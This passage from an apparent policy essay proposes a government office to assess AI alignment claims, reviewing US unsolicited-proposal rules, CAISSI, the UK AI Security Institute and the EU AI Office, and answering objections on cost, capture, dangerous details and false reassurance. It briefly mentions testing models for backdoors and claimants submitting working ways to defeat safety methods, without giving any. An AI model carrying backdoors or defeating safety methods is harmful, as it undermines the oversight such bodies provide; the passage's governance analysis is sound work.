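The rules would be a poor way to receive alignment claims, however, because they are meant to lead to a contract. They exclude a "contribution", an idea from somebody who doesn't intend to do further work on it for the government, and an outsider who only sends in a proof would be making one. Evaluators also have to consider the qualifications and experience of the key people, so they cannot read the proposal without knowing who wrote it. A favourable evaluation doesn't by itself justify a contract without open competition.

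Publishing a problem statement can also invalidate the proposals that respond to it, because a proposal may not address a requirement the agency has already published. But a proposal that responds to a "general statement of agency needs" still counts as the sender's own, so an office that wanted to use both routes would have to word its statements as general needs.

Some of the protections are worth copying. Officials may not invite other bids based on an idea from a proposal unless the sender agrees or the idea is available elsewhere. Outside evaluators must promise in writing not to disclose a proposal's contents. Claimants would be more willing to send unpublished work to an office that made the same promises.

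The government is revising these rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring has published a comparison of the old text with a 2025 version, which moves the rules to subpart 15.5. The new text lets agencies refuse to consider proposals that the sender distributes in bulk or submits to more than one agency at once. This would be a reasonable way to limit mass mailings, but a claimant who doesn't know which agency is responsible might be refused for submitting to two. An alignment office could avoid this by forwarding misdirected claims.

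Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the 2025 revisions as an interim measure, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026, but the 20 parts listed in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) do not include Part 15, which contains the rules on unsolicited proposals. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) says two more packages will cover the rest of the regulation.

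### What the government AI bodies do

The US centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under the remit set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates what their systems can do, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour. The remit does not mention judging alignment claims from companies or the public.

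CAISI has some of the access this work requires. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for working with developers, as EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes. The framework calls for companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

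*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a way to test models' hacking capabilities. Whether a model can break into computers is a separate question from whether it would do so against its users' wishes. Officials had still not published the framework on 10 September, a month after finishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how demanding the tests were.

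The UK government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models, conduct research and share information, but did not make it a regulator. Of the three bodies, AISI is the closest to having the staff and experience the proposed procedure needs, since it tests models, studies evaluation awareness and funds alignment research through the Alignment Project. But choosing research to fund is different from deciding whether a finished solution works.

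The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts independent of AI developers. It advises the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and can send it a formal alert about a serious risk. The panel's job is to warn of dangers, not to receive claims of success, but it could use an alert to challenge a company's false assurance. The Commission can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models.

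A government could assign the procedure to one of these bodies or create a separate office. An existing body has secure computers and agreements with companies. But it depends on those companies' goodwill for access, which could make it reluctant to publish a damaging finding. If it takes on the work, a separate unit should handle the companies' claims, and the unit's rules should require it to publish the results.

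### Objections

At an assumed $150 an hour, the 13,926 hours in the example would cost about $2.1 million a year, or roughly $1,000 per submission. Ten company claims a year at 800 hours each would bring the total to $3.3 million, before computing costs. That is about a third of CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year, which is itself about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A body with so little money should start with company claims, where a wrong answer could do the most harm, and a small trial of the public procedure. Governments will receive alignment claims even if they have no office to review them, and each official will then have to decide whom to believe.

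**Capture by one school of thought.** Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, and whoever writes the problem statements could exclude rival approaches without refuting them. The office can reduce this risk by appointing writers who disagree with each other, inviting public comment on the statements and accepting claims that fit none of them. It should also publish its refusal rates for each type of claim and approach. A high rate may only mean that an approach attracts weak submissions. Seeds written by people who favour that approach would help show whether readers treat it unfairly. These measures don't protect against a mistaken assumption that every school shares.

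Politicians could capture the office too. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 quotes concerns that the White House might politicise CAISSI's work. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. CAISSI had no permanent leader, and Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It still publishes some material, since NIST lists an item on a Chinese model released in mid-August and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. An office that can lose its director within days, as CAISSI did in April, is in a weak position to contradict a company the government favours, even if closer ties to the White House could bring it more attention and money, as some people argue. A law could give the director a fixed term and require the office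 to publish its findings by a set date.

**Dangerous details.** A claimant might demonstrate a flaw in a safety method by sending a working way to defeat it. The two-page summary should describe the flaw without the instructions, which should go in a sealed attachment that only a few cleared staff can open. The office can then warn the affected developer and agree on a publication date. It should tell the claimant that it has restricted the file, why, and when it will review that decision. The patent office did not do this under its secret warning system. Marking a document confidential may not keep it secret. Under the US rules on unsolicited proposals, officials must not use their confidentiality notice to withhold records that the Freedom of Information Act requires them to release. The office would need to find out which exemptions apply before it promised secrecy.

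**False official reassurance.** A company could advertise that a government office had found its method "worth studying", and many people would hear "safe". People have misread patents in the same way. The office should state in every favourable letter that it has not found the method safe to rely on, publish the letter in full and correct misleading quotations publicly. When the UK government founded its AI safety institute, it said the institute's tests were not meant to certify any system as safe. An office could do the same until it has the access and independence to judge whether a method is safe to rely on. It should not call a method safe to rely on if it can't test the version people will use or can't publish a bad result.
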